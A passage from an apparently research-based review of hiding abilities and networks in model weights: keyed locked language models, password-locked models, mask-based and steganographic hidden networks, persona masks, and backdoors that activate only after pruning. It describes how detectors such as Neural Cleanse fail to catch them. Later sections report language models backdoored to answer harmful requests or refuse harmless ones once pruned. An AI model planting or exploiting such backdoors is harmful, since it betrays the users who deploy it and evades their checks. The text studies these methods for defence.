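A developer might want several levels of access. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-weight model with three keys, each of which moves a different 5% of the weights. Users at the second level apply the first two keys, and users at the third level apply all three. During pretraining, they trained the carrier together with one keyed arrangement at a time, rotating through the three. Fine-tuning then added German at the first level, Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third, with an additional penalty to preserve the languages already learned.

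Each level learned its language, and later training did not erase the earlier ones. The model's loss on English text varied by less than 0.005 across the three stages.

The levels are cumulative, because the training never covers the second key without the first, so permission to use Turkish always includes German. This suits military-style clearances, but not a company that wants to give one customer access to virology and another access to cybersecurity. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, allow more flexible combinations by shrinking selected weight matrices for each user. They found that restrictions that do little harm separately can damage a model's other abilities when combined. Their method has no secret key, and anyone who holds the weights can run the full model. They therefore assume users can only send it queries.

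### Attempts to extract the biographies

An attacker who downloads a TLM can fine-tune it as well as prompt it. El Feghali and colleagues first considered an attacker who knows half of the private data and fine-tunes the carrier on it to try to extract the rest. They split the 400 biographies in half, trained on one half without using the key, and tested the model on the other. The two halves describe different people, so knowing one should not help with the other, apart from an occasional lucky guess at an age.

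The experiment compared three starting points: an ordinary model, a TLM that had not yet seen the biographies, and a TLM whose hidden network had memorized all of them. All three learned the training half perfectly within a few epochs (passes through the data), but scored zero on the other half throughout 100 epochs. The TLM that had memorized the biographies did not learn the training half noticeably faster than the others. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning of the carrier gives no easy access to facts stored for the hidden network.

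The second test simulated a partial leak of the key. El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of the correct swaps, from 5% to 100%, and averaged the results of 100 draws for each portion. The model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, and then its accuracy rose steeply.

The partial-key test does not rule out an attacker rebuilding the key piece by piece, because accuracy on the biographies is a coarse measure of progress. An attacker could instead track the loss on ordinary English text. The carrier and the hidden network both handle English well, while an incorrect swap probably raises the loss. If each correct swap lowered the loss a little, the attacker could use it to reconstruct the key even while recall of the biographies stayed at zero. The test also leaves open whether someone with most of the key could recover the facts by fine-tuning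 the partly rearranged model.

A third test found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which units the key moves, but not how it pairs them.

### Why a password in the prompt is weaker

El Feghali and colleagues contrast their results with those for password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion weights to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

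For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also tended to recover performance on others, even when the developers had given them different passwords.

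Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which uses scores of the model's own attempts instead of good examples. This training recovered most of the hidden performance on coding but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

A password-locked model uses the same weights in the same places whether or not the prompt contains the password. Its strong ability is therefore available in the published arrangement, and a little training can make the model use it all the time. In a TLM, the hidden network needs certain neurons in other layers. Fine-tuning the carrier changes the values of its weights, but there is no obvious way for this to produce that arrangement.

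The mechanism is plausible, but the two sets of experiments tested different things. Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills, while El Feghali and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack only on the biographies. One correct solution can prompt a model to use its full skill at mathematics, but a model can't work out one person's salary from another's. A closer comparison would be to fine-tune the carrier on a small amount of Spanish, or a few instructions, and check whether it learned faster than a model with no hidden network.

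This kind of attack does sometimes recover facts, however. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly "unlearned" certain facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This restored 88% of the models' accuracy from before unlearning. The same kind of attack recovered nothing from a TLM, which counts in the TLM's favour.

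Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests can overestimate robustness when the model learned the facts in a separate fine-tuning phase and not in pretraining. This may apply to the TLM, which learned its biographies in such a phase. Some of the TLM's resistance could also come from joint pretraining rather than from the permutation itself. In small models with 18 million weights, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a password lock trained in from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as one added later.

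### Publishing a locked ability or withholding it

A developer could avoid the extraction problem by publishing an ordinary model and sending authorised users a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that modifies the model. El Feghali and colleagues trained a Spanish adapter with about 1% as many weights as the model, and it learned the language about as well as the hidden network did. They prefer a key because it is far smaller than an adapter, and because serving many users is simpler with one set of weights than with a collection of adapters. They also argue that withholding trained weights goes against open science.

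The practical advantages are real, but the open-science argument is weaker. Outsiders can download all of a TLM's weights, but they can't study the locked ability without the key. The adapter is also much more secure, because as long as it stays private, the published file contains nothing to extract. A TLM gives every attacker a permanent copy of the locked ability, which the developer can't recall if someone later finds a better attack.

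Other researchers have also put the restricted ability in a separate part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a core model works with or without an added topic module, so a developer could release the core alone. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), Huang and Singh use a model with 30 billion weights that sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added private experts and let a trusted server decide which requests could use them. In 96 test events where the server should have refused access, no private expert ran. Their model is much larger than any TLM, but they assume that the attacker can't alter the weights or the server, while a TLM has to stay secure even when the attacker has both the weights and a computer to run them on.

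El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is limited. They tested three kinds of attack and offer no cryptographic proof. They list stronger attacks they did not try, including a structured search for the permutation, analysis of the network's internal activity, and combinations of weight statistics with knowledge of the secret task. They also note that larger models might leak in new ways.

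As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an attack on TLMs or a reply to the paper. Researchers could attempt an attack on the TLMs released by El Feghali's research group at McGill University, which have between 20 million and 650 million weights. McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the page for one of the smaller models, includes the key with the weights, so researchers can check whether a search has found the right swaps. That model has only been jointly pretrained on English and has no private ability to steal, but one can be added quickly. Fine-tuning the 180-million-weight model on the biographies took about half an hour on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

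## Experiments with masks over fixed weights

Researchers trying to understand pruning discovered that a mask can uncover a working network in untrained weights. Others later built carrier networks whose key selects or fills in weights, although several of these designs use more than a mask.

### Masks over random weights

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the "lottery ticket hypothesis". They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their initial random values and trained the smaller network again. It often did as well as the full one. Zhou, Lan and colleagues investigated why in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). They applied the mask to the initial random weights and tested the network without retraining it. It recognised nearly 40% of MNIST digits, compared with 10% for guessing. They used the term **supermask** for a mask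 that makes an untrained network perform a task.

The mask works in part because it came from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues found that the deleted weights had mostly shrunk toward zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction as training did. They improved the masking rule by keeping weights that ended up large and still had their original sign.

They then learned the mask directly, giving each weight an adjustable number that determines its probability of being switched on. Each training step samples a mask from these probabilities, measures the loss and adjusts the numbers, while the weights stay fixed. The table gives the best test accuracies in percent for a simple network on MNIST and one with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

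| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from a rule, random weights | 79.3 | 24.0 |
| Mask from a rule, weights of equal size | 86.3 | 41.0 |
| Learned mask, random weights | 95.3 | 65.3 |
| Learned mask, weights of equal size, rescaled | 98.0 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary training of the weights | 97.7 | 78.3 |

"Equal size" means that all the weights in a layer are set to the same magnitude, but each keeps its original random sign. Rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by a common factor to make up for the missing ones. With both adjustments, choosing which weights to keep worked almost as well as training them.

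### Edge-popup

The random draws have a drawback. A network has so many possible masks that training almost never tests the same one twice, which makes the gradients noisy. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed the randomness with an algorithm called edge-popup. Every weight has a score, and each layer uses only the weights whose scores are in its top k%. Training changes the scores and never the weights. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

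s ← s − α·(∂L/∂I_v)·Z_u·w

Here Z_u is the output of neuron u, I_v is the total input to neuron v, L is the loss and α is the step size. When the connection is on, it adds Z_u·w to the input of v. The score rises if this contribution would lower the loss. A tiny change in a score usually has no effect, because the weight stays either in the top k% or outside it, but the algorithm calculates the slope as if the switch could move smoothly. It also updates the scores of weights that are switched off, so these weights can be switched on again.

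The four weights from earlier can illustrate one step. Both inputs are 1, the picture is of a cat, and each layer keeps half its weights. Suppose raising the cat score by one unit would lower the loss by 1, raising the dog score by one unit would increase it by 1, and α is 0.05.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output it feeds | cat | cat | dog | dog |
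| Score before | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Change | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Score after | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Before the step, the second and fourth weights have the highest scores. The cat score is −1 and the dog score is 3, so the answer is "dog". After the step, the first and second weights have the highest scores. The cat score is now 1 and the dog score is 0, so the answer is "cat". The first weight, which had the lowest score before the step, has "popped up" into the network.

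On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they note that the number of possible masks is greatest when about half are kept. In a wide enough six-layer network, a mask that kept half the random weights matched the accuracy of the same network after full training. Widening the network helped even when the mask kept the same number of weights, so having more weights to choose from helps in itself.

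On ImageNet, which is much harder, a random Wide ResNet-50 masked to 30% of its weights reached 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34 has the same accuracy and slightly more weights (21.8 million, compared with 20.6 million). This is the paper's best-known result, but the 20.6 million weights were selected from 69 million, and training all 69 million gives 78.1%. The result also depends on the random weights having equal magnitude. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the masked network reached only 67.95%.

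In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) selected each connection's weight from several fixed random values instead of turning the connection on or off. With eight values per connection, a VGG-19 network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method is not a mask, because no connection is ever off, but it supports the same conclusion that selecting among random weights can achieve much of what training does. Theorists have proved that large enough random networks contain good subnetworks.

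### Many masks, one random network

A random network that contains a subnetwork for one task probably contains subnetworks for others. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses this to prevent forgetting, the same problem that led Cheung and colleagues to store several networks in one set of weights. The method keeps the random network's weights fixed and finds a separate mask for each task, so learning a new task can't damage an old one. The paper reports that the method extends to thousands of tasks.

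The user doesn't have to know which task an input belongs to. The method runs the network with a blend of all the masks, each with an adjustable coefficient, then uses the gradient to shift the coefficients towards the masks that make the output more confident. One extension stores the masks in a Hopfield network, a type of associative memory, whose size stays fixed as the number of tasks grows.

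These experiments show how many functions a set of weights can support, but they are a poor model of concealment. A random network has no public task, so publishing one would look odd. The weights also contain no information about the secret task, because they existed before anyone chose it, so everything specific to the task is in the mask. Zhou and colleagues observe that the mask and the random seed that generated the weights are enough to rebuild the whole network, which means a receiver who has both doesn't need to download the weights.

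### Disguising a finished network

A useful carrier's weights must perform a public task and also contain part of the secret. A group at Fudan University has built several such carriers because neural methods for hiding pictures inside other pictures need an encoder to hide the secret picture and a decoder to recover it. These networks can take up more than 100 megabytes, and they must reach their users without attracting attention.

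In *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the sender starts with a trained secret network and uses gradients on the secret and public tasks to find filters that matter a great deal to the first and little to the second. The sender fine-tunes these filters on the secret task and freezes them, then resets all the others to random values and trains those until the complete network does the public task. Repeating the procedure with fewer frozen filters each time leaves more filters for the public task.

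The receiver recovers the hidden network by keeping the frozen filters and dropping the rest, which amounts to a mask over whole filters. The sender writes the list of frozen filters into the last bits of some of the carrier's weights, chosen by the key. Because the networks use batch normalization, the sender also has to hide the secret network's stored averages there.

The group's other 2023 scheme, described earlier, inserts removable filters into a finished secret network. It again uses gradients to help choose the positions. Li and colleagues found that this gave over three points more accuracy than inserting filters at random when the carrier was 1.2 times the size of the secret network. The carriers in the results below were 1.5 to 1.6 times the size of the secret networks. An encrypted record of which filters to remove is stored in one additional filter, whose position depends on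 the key.

The table compares each hidden network with the original secret network, and each carrier with an ordinary network of the same design. Denoising scores are in decibels (dB). A higher score means the denoised picture is closer to the original, and each extra 6 dB halves the typical pixel error. The score for outlining pets is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. All other scores are accuracies.

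| Scheme | Secret task | Original → recovered | Public task | Ordinary → carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected filters | Clothing pictures | 93.99% → 93.80% | CIFAR-10 | 93.46% → 93.02% |
| Selected filters | Denoising | 28.98 → 28.92 dB | Outlining pets | 87.68% → 87.05% |
| Inserted filters | Clothing pictures | 93.67% → 93.67% | CIFAR-10 | 91.45% → 90.52% |
| Inserted filters | Denoising | 27.42 → 27.42 dB | Outlining pets | 76.67% → 75.43% |

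The first scheme also hid HiDDeN's decoder in a traffic-sign classifier. The decoder made no more errors than before, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 99.81%. Both schemes therefore perform well on both the hidden task and the original one. Neither study reports what happens when someone applies the wrong key.

The evidence that the hidden networks are hard to detect is much weaker. For each scheme, the researchers trained about a hundred carriers and a hundred ordinary networks, summarised each network's weights in a 100-bin histogram, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. On 40 test networks, the two classifiers for the first scheme were right 47.5% and 50% of the time, and the one for the second scheme was right 52.5% of the time. These scores are no better than guessing, but the test was small enough that a detector with a true accuracy of 60% would score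 50% or less about once in eight attempts.

A histogram also discards the weights' positions, which an inspector who knows the method would examine. In the second scheme, the filter that contains the record might stand out because it keeps its random initial values while the sender trains the filters around it. Li and colleagues also ran a backdoor detector, which did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence that the hidden network is hard to detect, because it has no trigger for such a detector to find.

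One of their side experiments suggests that a carrier looks different from an ordinary network unless the sender takes precautions. When they trained it without a term that matches its weights to those of an ordinary network, the standard deviation in the second convolutional layer was 0.147, compared with 0.173 for the ordinary network. With the term, the two values agreed to four decimal places.

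### Filling the gaps with a key

The group's next design avoids hiding a list of filters in the carrier. In Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network*, the published network, PUSNet, removes noise from pictures. Some of its weights are zero. One key fills these gaps with random numbers that turn the network into an encoder, and a second key fills them with other numbers that turn it into a decoder:

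public network: W⊙M

encoder: W⊙M + W_e⊙M̄

decoder: W⊙M + W_r⊙M̄

M̄ is the reverse of the mask M, with ones where M has zeros. The keys are seeds for the random weights W_e and W_r, so they can be short. In the reverse of the earlier masking example, the published weights are (2, 0, 1, 0) and the answer is "cat". A key that generates −1 and 3 to replace the zeros changes the weights to (2, −1, 1, 3) and the answer to "dog".

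The mask is not secret, because anyone can see the zeros. Training adds up the losses of all three tasks and adjusts only the shared weights W⊙M, which have to work with each set of filler. A TrojanNet is trained in a similar way.

On photographs from the COCO collection, PUSNet raised the quality of noisy pictures from 22.1 to 32.95 dB. The same architecture trained only to denoise reached 33.68 dB, so concealment increased the typical pixel error by about 6%. The encoder's output was very close to the cover picture, at 39.1 dB. The decoder was weaker, at 27.0 dB, with visible noise in the recovered secrets. All four specialised methods in the comparison, including HiNet, did better by over 1 dB. In a direct comparison with the selected-filter scheme, PUSNet lost less quality on its public task, 0.73 dB against 1.24 dB, but the earlier scheme's decoder was better by about 1.6 dB.

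Li and colleagues then tried 1,000 random keys on PUSNet. The average quality of the results was below 9 dB for both the encoder and the decoder, which is useless, so guessing keys at random doesn't work. An inspector with examples of hidden pictures could do better by ignoring the keys and training the missing weights, whose positions are visible, by gradient descent until the network decoded the pictures. The study doesn't test this.

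The researchers measured the distance between PUSNet's weight distribution and those of two ordinary denoisers trained with slightly different settings. PUSNet was no further from either than they were from each other, but three networks are too few to establish much. An inspector would also notice the exact zeros in PUSNet's weights, but pruned networks have them too, so they would not prove that a second network is hidden.

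*StegaINR4MIH* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) hides secret pictures in a network that represents another picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. A key replaces the network's most important weights with random ones, and the network then produces a different picture. Two secret pictures fitted into one network with a quality above 42 dB, and five with a quality above 39 dB. However, the important weights are the largest ones in the original network, so an inspector who knows the method has a good idea of where the key acts.

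### Several keys in one network

PUSNet has one pair of keys, so everyone who uses it can read everyone else's hidden pictures. Wei, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Multi-Key Image Steganography with Key Isolation*, trained the network with two pairs. On COCO photographs, the right key recovered secrets at about 29 dB, and the other user's key did almost exactly as well. Testing with random keys could not have revealed this weakness. The shared weights had apparently learned one general decoder, which worked with any filler used in training. In pictures from their tests, even a random key sometimes revealed faint outlines of the secret.

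PUSNet-MK addresses this with a loss for mismatched keys, which trains the network to output something close to the cover picture when a user applies the wrong key. The quality of secrets decoded with the other user's key then fell to about 8.5 dB, roughly the score of two unrelated photographs. With the right key, it rose to about 33 dB. However, the cover pictures changed more visibly, and their quality fell from 38.7 to about 34.4 dB.

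Adding users made recovery worse, but not steadily. At one setting, the right keys gave about 33 dB with two pairs, 25 dB with three and 29 dB with four. At another, four pairs gave only 20 dB. These jumps suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. The wrong keys stayed near 9 dB throughout.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a detector called SRNet can recognise the pictures their encoder produces. It was right less than 60% of the time with fewer than 30 pictures, but more than 70% with over 40. This affects people who use the hidden encoder, but it doesn't show whether an inspector could find the encoder in the published weights.

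### Personas in trained language models

A mask can also change the behaviour of an ordinary trained model. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, applied masks to two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model from Alibaba, with between 8 and 14 billion weights. They changed no weights and trained nothing. To make a mask, they run a small set of texts that express a persona through the model and record how active each neuron is. Each weight then gets a score:

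score = |weight| × average activity of its input

A weight of 2 with an average input of 0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with an average input of 1 scores 0.5. The mask keeps the highest-scoring weights that feed each neuron and switches off the rest, often 60% of the weights. For opposite personas, such as seeking and rejecting power, a contrastive version favours weights whose inputs differ most between the two sets of texts.

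In one test, the model must choose the answer that fits a persona. The table below shows the percentage of Llama-2-13B's answers that matched. The contrastive column gives the better result from two pruning rules.

| Persona | Prompt only | Contrastive mask | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks power | 41.0 | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Seeks wealth | 44.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Hallucination | 58.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |

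The masks scored higher than instructions in the prompt every time, but fine-tuning scored higher than the masks. The test appears to offer two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50%, and the power-seeking mask scored only slightly higher than that. The masks also did better than prompts at playing characters from five scripts, but the baseline there is doubtful because the paper gives identical prompt scores for two different Llama models on all five, which looks like a copying error.

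Ye and colleagues also tried to give models each of the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types, though they accept that Myers–Briggs is not a validated psychological test. The best setting succeeded 75% of the time. Masks for opposite traits differed very little, by 1.34% on average for introversion and extraversion and by 0.75% for intuition and sensing. Some neighbouring types remained indistinguishable.

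The masks seem to act through particular parts of the model. The researchers applied a mask for one type to Llama-3-8B and restored single layers to their unmasked state. Restoring an attention layer usually made little difference, but restoring one early feed-forward layer reversed the model's preference on one of the four traits and nearly removed it on another. General ability declined slightly under the masks, from 37.8% to as low as 36.2% on MMLU, and from 67.5% to 65.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

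The word "secretly" in the title can mislead, because Meta and Alibaba did not plant these personas. The models learned to imitate many kinds of writer from their training text, and they can already adopt a persona when prompted, though less reliably. There is also no key, since anyone with similar example texts can calculate a similar mask. The experiment therefore shows that a mask can bring out behaviour latent in a model, but not that a sender can put a chosen ability into a model and keep it from everyone without a key.

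### Which designs use a mask alone

A strict test of hiding by mask would need a carrier network that performs an ordinary task, a hidden network that appears when certain weights are set to zero, and a key that keeps the positions of those weights secret. Most of the studies meet only some of these requirements.

| Study | Published weights | What produces the other network | Mask alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
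| Zhou and colleagues, Ramanujan and colleagues, *Supermasks in Superposition* | Random, no public task | A learned mask | Yes, apart from rescaling in some tests |
| Li and colleagues, selected filters | Trained | A secret list of filters to keep, and stored averages | No |
| Li and colleagues, inserted filters | Trained | A secret list of filters to remove | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, PUSNet; Wei and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | Trained | New random weights generated from a key | No |
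| Ye and colleagues | Trained | A mask calculated from example texts | Yes, but with no key and nothing planted |

Only the scheme with inserted filters combines a trained carrier, a secret key and a mask that adds no weights. It works, but nobody has shown that its carrier looks ordinary to an inspector who knows the method. The carrier's layers probably also have unusual widths, because the scheme inserts filters wherever they help most. None of these studies shows that a secret mask over individual weights in a trained carrier can withstand inspection by someone who knows the method.

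Zhou and colleagues cite 2018 work by Arun Mallya and colleagues, who learned masks that adapt a single network to several tasks. A sender could similarly publish a normally trained network as the carrier, search for a mask that makes it do the secret task, and give the mask privately to the receiver. The weights would contain no trace of the secret task, because the sender would not have prepared them for it. But the mask would then hold everything specific to that task, and at up to one bit per weight it would be far longer than a password. The sender would still have to deliver a large secret file, which hiding a network was supposed to avoid.

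An inspector who searches a suspicious network for a mask that does the secret task may well find one. That is not enough to show that anybody planted a network, because edge-popup finds such masks in random weights too.

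## Experiments in which the user's own pruning applies the mask

When the user's own pruning applies the mask, the attacker doesn't need a key and only has to predict well which weights the pruning tool will delete. The full network is the carrier, and the network that remains after pruning is the hidden one. Both perform the same public task, but the hidden network also misbehaves.

### Misbehaviour that stays and compensation that goes

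Pruning tools mostly delete small weights, because these usually affect the output least. The attacker trains the misbehaviour into weights that are likely to survive, then adjusts the weights that are likely to be pruned until they cancel it out. When the user prunes the network, the cancelling weights are removed and the misbehaviour reappears.

For example, suppose a classifier computes its score for "boat" from four inputs with weights (3, 2, −1, −1). The first input responds to boat-like shapes, and the other three respond to the attacker's trigger. The pruning tool deletes the two smallest weights.

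| Picture | Inputs | Score as published | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| With the trigger | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Each weight that pruning deletes is smaller than the weight of 2 that produces the misbehaviour, but together these smaller weights cancel it until pruning removes them. The trigger therefore has no effect on the published network, and even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong.

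Tian, Suya and colleagues demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021). In their scenario, a model repository tests a network for backdoors, and a developer then downloads it and prunes it to fit on a phone. The developer checks the pruned network's accuracy but trusts the repository's security tests.

Tian and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, then pruned whole filters. Before pruning, the trigger reduced accuracy by about one percentage point at most. After 30% pruning, it produced the attacker's chosen label in 89.5% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the network and dataset. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact pruning rate. When they prepared networks for any rate from 30% to 50%, the attack success rate stayed above 89% across that range, except in one network, where it was 65%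 at 30% pruning. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* reports that deleting 10% of individual weights reliably activated a backdoor in most of the architectures tested.

### Two of every four weights

Deleting scattered weights makes a network smaller but not necessarily faster, because graphics processors work best on regular blocks of numbers. Nvidia's chips since the A100 therefore support **2:4 sparsity**, in which two of every four neighbouring weights in a row are zero. This can make a network run up to twice as fast. The standard tool keeps the two largest-magnitude weights in each group of four and deletes the others.

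This rule can delete a large weight because its neighbours are larger. For example, if a row has the magnitudes 9, 8, 7, 1 in the first group and 4, 3, 2, 1 in the second, the tool keeps 9, 8, 4 and 3, which add up to 24, and deletes the 7. If it first swaps the 7 with the 3, it keeps 9, 8, 7 and 4, which add up to 28.

Some tools therefore search for a better column order before they prune, and reorder the layer's inputs to match so that its function stays the same. The new order can spoil the attack, because pruning now keeps the 7, which may be part of the compensation that suppresses the misbehaviour, and removes the 3, which may carry some of the misbehaviour.

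Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Until Sparse*, found a way to make the mask immune to this search. (This is a different Guo from the designer of the TrojanNet.) They require every weight meant for deletion to be no larger in magnitude than the median of its row. The proof is short:

1. Whatever the column order, 2:4 sparsity keeps exactly half of each row.
2. Under the bound, the weights that survive without reordering are the larger half of each row. No other half has a greater total magnitude.
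3. No column order can therefore improve on the original one. Any order that does equally well keeps the same weights, unless some magnitudes are tied.

The row above breaks the bound because the tool deletes the 7, which is above the median of 3.5. If the same numbers came in the order 9, 8, 2, 1 and 7, 4, 3, 1, the row would satisfy the bound. The tool would already keep 9, 8, 7 and 4, so reordering could not improve the result.

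The theorem guarantees which mask the user's pruning will apply, but it doesn't guarantee that the pruned network will misbehave. Because this kind of pruning doesn't change the surviving weights, an attacker who knows the mask can produce the same pruned network as the user and measure how well the attack works before publishing anything.

The bound also leaves a detectable pattern, because every group of four weights then contains exactly two from the larger half of its row's weights. If large and small weights fell at random within a row, only about three in eight groups would. An inspector could count these groups without knowing the trigger or the misbehaviour, but none of the detectors in the paper's experiments checks for this pattern.

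### Results on ten image classifiers

Guo, Brau and colleagues tested ten architectures: a simple network on MNIST, eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They compared the row bound with a looser one, which applies only within each group of four and guarantees the mask only if the tool doesn't reorder columns. They also reran the method of Tian and colleagues. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

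| Method | As published | After 2:4 pruning | After reordering and 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' method | 1.4 | 99.4 | 67.9 |
| Bound within each group of four | 3.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Bound across each row | 4.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Reordering cut the older method's success rate to 29.9% on one convolutional network, but the rate stayed above 91% on the MNIST network and the transformer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the method, which Tian and colleagues designed for a different kind of pruning.

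The formal guarantee made little practical difference. With the looser bound, reordering affected only the MNIST network, where the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. A drawback of the row bound is that the trigger already worked on this network 9.5% of the time before pruning, compared with 0.3% under the looser bound.

Pruning usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but here it raised the average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.0% to 92.9% under the row bound, probably because the attacker trains the pruned network first and then adds the compensation around it. A user would probably be pleased, but an inspector might find the increase odd.

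Most of these experiments used Nvidia's pruning library. PyTorch's version prunes only fully connected layers, and a typical convolutional network has just one, which leaves little room for compensation. Guo, Brau and colleagues replaced that layer with three, and the attack then succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Anyone who compared the network with the standard design would see the two extra layers.

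### Backdoor detectors before and after pruning

Guo, Brau and colleagues tried three defences on the published networks. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign pictures to each class, and flags a class if its patch is unusually small. It never flagged the attacker's class. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether one of them can force a particular answer. It never ranked the attacker's class among its top three suspects. Neither test covered the transformer.

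The third defence, CLP, deletes channels that amplify their inputs abnormally. It left the networks working normally, but 2:4 pruning still activated the backdoor, with success rates of 96.9% or more. Users may also fine-tune a pruned network to recover accuracy. Fine-tuning on an amount of clean pictures equal to 10% of the training data left the backdoor's success rate at 99.7% or higher.

The failures of Neural Cleanse and ABS are not very surprising, because the attacker had trained the published networks to ignore the trigger. Tian and colleagues ran the more informative test by applying detectors again after pruning. They used Neural Cleanse and MNTD, a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored networks. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 at a pruning rate the attacker knew. They give the probability that the detector rates a backdoored network as more suspicious than a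 clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Network | MNTD, published | MNTD, pruned | Neural Cleanse, published | Neural Cleanse, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Each score comes from comparing only five backdoored networks with ten clean ones, but the improvement is large and consistent. The improvement was less reliable when the attacker had prepared for a range of pruning rates, and Neural Cleanse then scored just 0.18 on the pruned VGG-16.

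On the traffic signs, MNTD gave some of the published backdoored networks much lower suspicion scores than clean ones, with scores as low as 0.01. Treating low scores as the sign of a backdoor would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Tian and colleagues traced this to the training method, since networks trained to survive compression got unusually low scores even when they had no backdoor. A very high or very low score may therefore be a reason to examine a network more closely.

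Tian and colleagues compare the attack to an old software flaw called "time of check, time of use", in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. They propose testing the network in the form in which it will run.

### Language models

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich brought the attack to language models in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. They targeted the three pruning methods available through vLLM, a popular program for running such models:

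- **Magnitude pruning** deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values.
- **Wanda** scores weights much as the persona masks do, by magnitude and input activity on some sample text, and deletes the lowest scores in each row.
- **SparseGPT** uses a related score, but it also adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was.

The attacker doesn't know which pruning method, sparsity or sample text the user will choose, but this hardly matters because the three methods largely agree on which weights are least important. Egashira and colleagues estimated importance scores on the original model, trained the misbehaviour into high-scoring weights, and repaired the model by adjusting a small number of the lowest-scoring ones. In most settings, pruning deleted more than 99% of the weights used for the repair, even with different sample text.

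The experiments covered five models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three kinds of misbehaviour: answering harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), refusing harmless ones, and working the name "McDonald's" into answers. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, for the three main models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

| Pruning | Answers harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Inserts "McDonald's" |
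|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0–9.3 | 0.5–2.1 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 92.3–95.7 | 92.7–95.5 | 61.5–94.3 |
| Wanda, 20% | 91.7–93.3 | 91.1–93.7 | 27.3–75.5 |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0 | 97.2–98.4 | 96.6–99.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–76.7 | 63.2–96.3 | 62.5–83.5 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7 | 51.3–78.8 | 9.1–24.9 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3 | 67.8–98.7 | 34.0–62.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7 | 21.4–47.9 | 4.7–34.7 |

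The abstract gives the highest figure for each misbehaviour (95.7%, 98.7% and 99.5%) and describes the attack as consistently strong under all three pruning methods. That description is fair for magnitude pruning and Wanda, except for inserted content at 20% sparsity, but too generous for SparseGPT. When Egashira and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune the attacked Llama to 2:4 sparsity, it answered 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the original Llama pruned the same way. Pruning alone can weaken a model's safety training, so the rise from the unpruned rate overstates the attack's effect.

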